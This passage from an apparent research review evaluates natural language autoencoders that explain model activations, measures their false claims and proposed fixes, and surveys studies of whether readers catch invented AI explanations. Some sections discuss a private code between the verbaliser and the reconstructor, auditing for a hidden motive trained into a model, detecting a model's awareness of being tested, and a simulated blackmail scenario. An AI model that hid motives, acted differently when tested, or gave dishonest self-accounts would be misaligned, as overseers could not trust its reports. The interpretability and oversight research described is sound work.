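where a score of 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the reconstruction depends on the claim. Dingeto calls such a claim "grounded", but this is different from support in the source text, because a reconstruction can also depend on a false claim.

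Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims in explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations had an average score of 0.84, but only 2.1% of the claims passed at a threshold of 0.05 (4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10). Rewording the explanations lowered the score only to 0.75, while blanking out the words that carry meaning lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor seems to rely on the general subject and very little on any single detail.

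The 2% figure is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. It recovered only 28% of topics known to be in the activations. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would be nearer 8%, which is still small. The estimate also depends on the quality of the edits. When one language model made the edits, about a third changed more than the intended claim, which inflated the apparent share roughly sevenfold. Dingeto used another editor, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

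The share may be low partly because the activations lack much of the detail. Simple classifiers trained on them recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. When details are missing, a verbaliser that has learned to write several detailed sentences about every activation will tend to guess them.

Dingeto also found false words that the reconstruction did depend on. In an experiment with simple made-up stories, the explanation for a story about Mia, a forest and a compass placed Mia "at the market carrying a mirror" and still scored 0.94. Changing "mirror" to another wrong object lowered the score, so the reconstructor had learned to treat the false word as a signal. Most of this dependence disappeared with a separately trained reconstructor, which suggests that the original pair had developed a private code.

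The evidence for private codes in full-size NLAs is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Denamganaï found that an outside reconstructor reconstructed activations from the explanations for Qwen2.5-7B at least as well as the original one did, but for Gemma-3-12B the original did somewhat better.

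### Attempts to reduce false claims

In Flow-NLA, the method Lek and colleagues propose, the reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. Suppose the arrow points right, to (1, 0), but noise has moved the copy to (0.55, 0.5). With the noise level in their example, the copy alone makes "right" about 51% likely and "up" about 44%. The word "horizontal" rules out "up" and raises "right" to about 96%, so this true statement now improves the score, which it did not do before.

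These are the shares of unsupported and contradicted claims for each version, in per cent:

| Model | Released NLA | Rerun of the original method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful for predicting properties of the text as those from the reruns. Most of the benefit was that false claims did not become more common during training, but well over half the claims still lacked support. The new reward also doesn't check claims against the text, so a false statement that helps to remove noise can still increase the reward.

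Dingeto concluded that changing only the verbaliser was not enough. When it was rewarded for claims that the reconstruction depends on, it rearranged its sentences, but no more of the individual claims affected the reconstruction. Picking the most truthful of five explanations lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read in its activations by adding small classifiers during training that have to find those facts.

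In the made-up stories, explanations of RECAP-trained models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, Dingeto tested whether explanations correctly reported which of 64 chosen words had occurred in the text. With RECAP, 44% to 46% of the reported words were correct, compared with 6% without it. A separate classifier that read the activation was much more reliable, distinguishing true claims from false ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still scored 0.95 when Dingeto inserted false words chosen to keep the reconstruction score high.

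RECAP requires access to the model's training, and if the added classifiers are removed, the facts again become harder to read within a few hundred training steps. It also didn't help with words that Dingeto had not chosen, so it would be of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, although a main reason to use NLAs is to find the unexpected.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried several extensions on Qwen3-8B. Their verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted summary of earlier positions in the text. In a short final phase of training, Claude Opus 4.8 rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This phase made the verbaliser's claims about the text substantially more accurate, but made it worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

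When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations became vague. One source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the penalised version described the text as an "academic event or presentation announcement". The second explanation has fewer errors but gives the reader very little information. When the penalty applied only during the short phase, the explanations became only slightly vaguer.

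Longer training did not always help. Results on all evaluations improved during the first 100 steps, but the explanations then became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving. These details may contribute too little to reconstruction to justify including them in an explanation of limited length.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the source text from the activation and a separate model to answer questions about the reconstruction. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general content and 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest competing method. A person can compare the reconstruction with the original text, so errors are easier to find.

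### Evidence that the explanations are useful

The strongest evidence for NLAs comes from a fault they helped trace. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. Across five such conversations, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would answer in and almost never other foreign languages.

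This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They searched for such data and found it. Because the data exists independently of the NLA, it is strong evidence for the general theme of the explanations, even if some of their sentences are false.

A second kind of evidence comes from editing an explanation and using the edit to change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the explanation and made matching changes, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activation. When they made this change large enough, the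 model stopped using "rabbit", and about half the time it ended the line with "mouse" or "house", as intended.

That edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely, but another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers prompted Opus for an odd number, while a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the difference to the activation, odd answers became much more common, even though the edit did not mention any particular number. But the effect depends on details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original behaviour through Anthropic's public API.

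Both experiments show that the text can point to directions in the activations that affect behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the second as evidence that the NLA captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added difference works like a new instruction that even numbers bring a penalty. The result would be the same in either case.

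In a staged investigation, an AI auditor without access to the training data had to discover a hidden motive that Anthropic's researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other tools for studying activations. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could guess a writer's native language more accurately from NLA explanations than from the writer's own text. The explanations evidently contain information that the model does not readily state when asked.

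### Claims about the text and claims about the model

A checker can read a text to test whether it mentions Jonn Hart's real name, but not to test a claim such as "the model suspects that this is a safety test". Lek and colleagues therefore left claims about hidden computation out of their scores, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their analysis of errors to claims about the text. The error rates don't directly measure the accuracy of claims about what a model believes or intends, which are the claims that make NLAs attractive.

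Those claims could be more reliable than the invented names, because a belief that affects many words may leave a stronger trace in the activations than a single detail does. They could also be less reliable, because the verbaliser learned from the starting summaries to write about what a model might be thinking. Many errors in claims about the text are a reason for caution, but they do not show how reliable those other claims are.

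Researchers can test a few claims about a model's processing by changing its input, as they do with written reasoning. Denamganaï added hints to multiple-choice questions and reran them without the hints to find out which answers the hints had caused. A simple classifier could detect the hint's influence in the activations of both models tested. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and AI judges could tell little from them about whether it had affected the answer. Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and neither longer training nor their extensions improved the results. They suspect that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's classifier results suggest that, in at least the two models tested, the activations do contain this information but the verbaliser omits it.

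Nobody can observe whether a model truly suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the explanations changed in the expected direction. Explanations mentioned testing more often in test conversations than in ordinary use. They generally mentioned it less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic or pushed the activations away from awareness of being tested, and more often when the researchers pushed the activations toward that awareness. This pattern held even in conversations where the model never mentioned a test. But in a simulated blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

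These results show that the explanations respond to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference need not be a belief. An activation that recorded artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to suggest hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses with other methods. This worked for the language-switching fault because there was training data to search. A model with a hidden motive might leave no such record, and the model's own account could be dishonest. Šekrst and Geld therefore call the recommendation "sound exactly where it is least needed".

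## Whether readers notice invented explanations

Most readers have no checker to help them decide whether to believe an AI model's answer and the fluent explanation that comes with it. Experiments usually count how many wrong answers readers accept, which researchers call "overreliance", rather than how many invented claims they notice. The two are connected because an explanation that supports a wrong answer must contain a false claim, an unsupported claim or a gap in its logic.

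### Exam problems that readers could not solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted readers who could follow an explanation but not check the answer. The mathematics, physics and chemistry problems came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

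There were 25 people in each of five groups, and each group saw something different:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace, the text it wrote before answering
- the answer with a summary of that trace, much as commercial chat apps show it
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that it was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which that other model gave reasons for and against it

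The measure of false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. These are the judgments of the group with one-sided explanations:

| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 74 | 58 |
| Rejected | 26 | 42 |

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted = 58 / (74 + 58) = 43.9%

The results for all five groups, in per cent, were:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
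|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. In their own figures, however, false trust was highest when people saw the answer alone. People did accept more wrong answers with one-sided explanations, but only by about four percentage points. With roughly 100 wrong answers per group, a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance. All the differences in wrong answers accepted are smaller than that, including the seven-point benefit of two-sided explanations.

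False trust can also fall when readers are no better at rejecting wrong answers. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted almost exactly as many wrong answers as people who saw the answer alone. Their false trust was lower only because they accepted more right answers, which made the denominator larger. The measure also depends on how often the AI is right. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and readers had behaved as they did with one-sided explanations, false trust would have been 8%, but they would still have accepted 58% of the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted is therefore easier to interpret.

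### Planted errors and a confident tone

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested more directly whether readers notice invented details. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and edited others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied how confident the explanations sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "it is evident that". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

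| Explanation | People who reported an error (%) | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 2.22 |

A third of the people who saw an invented detail reported no error, although they could see the picture and had been asked to look for errors. Missing steps were much harder to notice, probably because they leave nothing in the text to point at. Six vision-language models given the same task also did worst on missing steps. Some of these steps may have seemed too obvious to state.

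Participants seem to have been more willing to report an error when they disagreed with the verdict, but hardly better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. When the verdict matched the label in the dataset, 51% of participants reported an error in explanations with an invented detail, compared with 78% when it didn't match. False alarms also rose, from 4% to 27% of the explanations without a planted error. The difference in reporting rates between the two kinds of explanation was therefore about the same in both cases, at 47 and 51 points.

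A confident tone led people to report fewer errors. They reported errors in 40.5% of confident explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hedged ones, while their trust and their agreement with the verdict barely changed. These rates appear to include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms.

### Explanations with and without sources

A larger experiment separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, registered their design and analysis in advance and recruited 308 American adults. Each person answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions of fact with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. To get explanations for the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer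 was correct. These are the shares of people who gave the same answer as Theta, in per cent:

| What Theta provided | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Averaged over the versions with and without sources, explanations raised agreement with right answers from 70% to 79% and with wrong answers from 73% to 80%. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without explanations because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation to the bare answer would still count as a small improvement on the false-trust measure, which fell from 53.8% to 51.4%.

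Sources made participants more likely to agree with Theta's right answers and less likely to agree with its wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong and provided sources, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and even they were misled most of the time. The links were also real and mostly accurate, so clicking on one could lead a reader to evidence against a wrong answer. A fabricated or irrelevant source would not provide that evidence and could make the answer look more credible.

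Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

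### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Readers may give an explanation a high trust rating because it is sound or because they missed its flaws. Researchers can test whether readers notice errors by planting some and asking readers to find them. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people who missed a planted error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, nearly the same as the 3.23 for explanations with no planted error. People who noticed an error gave an average of 1.99. Trust correlated much more strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82) than with error detection (−0.45, negative because people who reported errors trusted the system less).

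The two measures can also move separately. A confident tone reduced reported errors without changing trust. The reverse happened in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), where 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration. One interface showed ordinary source citations. The other split the AI's answers into claims, matched each one with evidence from the papers, and marked unsupported claims and omissions. With the second interface, average trust fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but people edited the drafts about as much. Similarity to the original draft was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for ordinary citations, on a scale where 1 means no edits. This measures how much people edited, not whether they removed the errors, so a few well-chosen corrections would hardly affect it.

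An explanation can also seem helpful without showing how the AI reached its answer. In a study by Palod and colleagues, people said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said the same of only 56.5% of the reasoning traces from the model that gave the answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8% of the time. When they didn't, the figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of 16 people took ChatGPT's explanations as at least a partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. They could not know from that impression whether the explanations were causally faithful.

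Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of such experiments, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which studies often treat as one. Someone may doubt an answer but use it anyway, or check it and still miss the error. A yes-or-no question about errors can also mislead, because a reader can say "yes" after noticing the wrong thing. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) has participants comment on the step they think is wrong, and counts how often their feedback leads the model to a correct answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) also tests whether people can locate the faulty step and measures this separately from their trust.

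### What helps readers and what does not

Links to evidence have the best support, but mainly when they make checking easy. The experiments on Theta and *PaperTrail* don't directly conflict, because the NASA participants had source citations in both conditions. The interface that matched evidence to every claim gave them more to read in the suggested 20 minutes per task, and they rated it less usable. More detailed evidence may not change what people do if they don't have time to use it.

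Two-sided explanations look promising but need a larger test. On problems that participants said they could not solve, false trust was 45.9% with two-sided explanations and 43.9% with the reasoning trace, so the advantage disappeared for the readers who most needed help. The reasons against an answer can also lack substance. In one published example, R1 solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer were mistakes that someone could make, such as treating an even function as odd. Such reasons may encourage general caution, but they don't show a reader where a particular solution goes wrong.

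Quality scores gave the clearest improvement. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could not see the picture judged answers more accurately when shown the combined visual fidelity and contrastiveness score than when shown the explanation alone or a random number. What the score was called made little difference, so people seem to have responded to the number itself. Scores that tracked the model's accuracy more closely helped more. A list of the details that the checker could and could not confirm helped at least as much as the visual fidelity score it replaced, but replacing the contrastiveness score with a similar description made judgments worse. These gains depend on a checker that is right most of the time, and people could come to rely on a bad score just as they rely on a bad explanation.

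General warnings do little. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Another experiment, with 400 people, tested adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words and leaving the reader to infer the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better across three kinds of task.

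Findings also differ on whether explanations reduce overreliance. The title of a 2023 maze experiment listed in the review states that they can. The results may differ because tracing a suggested route through a maze is much easier than redoing an exam problem. Explanations may help people when checking them takes less work than solving the task, and mostly persuade people when it doesn't.

All these experiments were short, and most participants were online workers paid a few dollars. Many could not inspect the evidence, either because the researchers withheld the picture or because the problem was too hard. Real users may know more about their own situation and can search elsewhere or ask the model again. But participants knew they were judging an AI's answers, and in several studies half of those answers were wrong. Someone who meets one wrong answer in fifty while trying to book a flight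 or understand a test result may be much less alert. Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies of such everyday use are rare.
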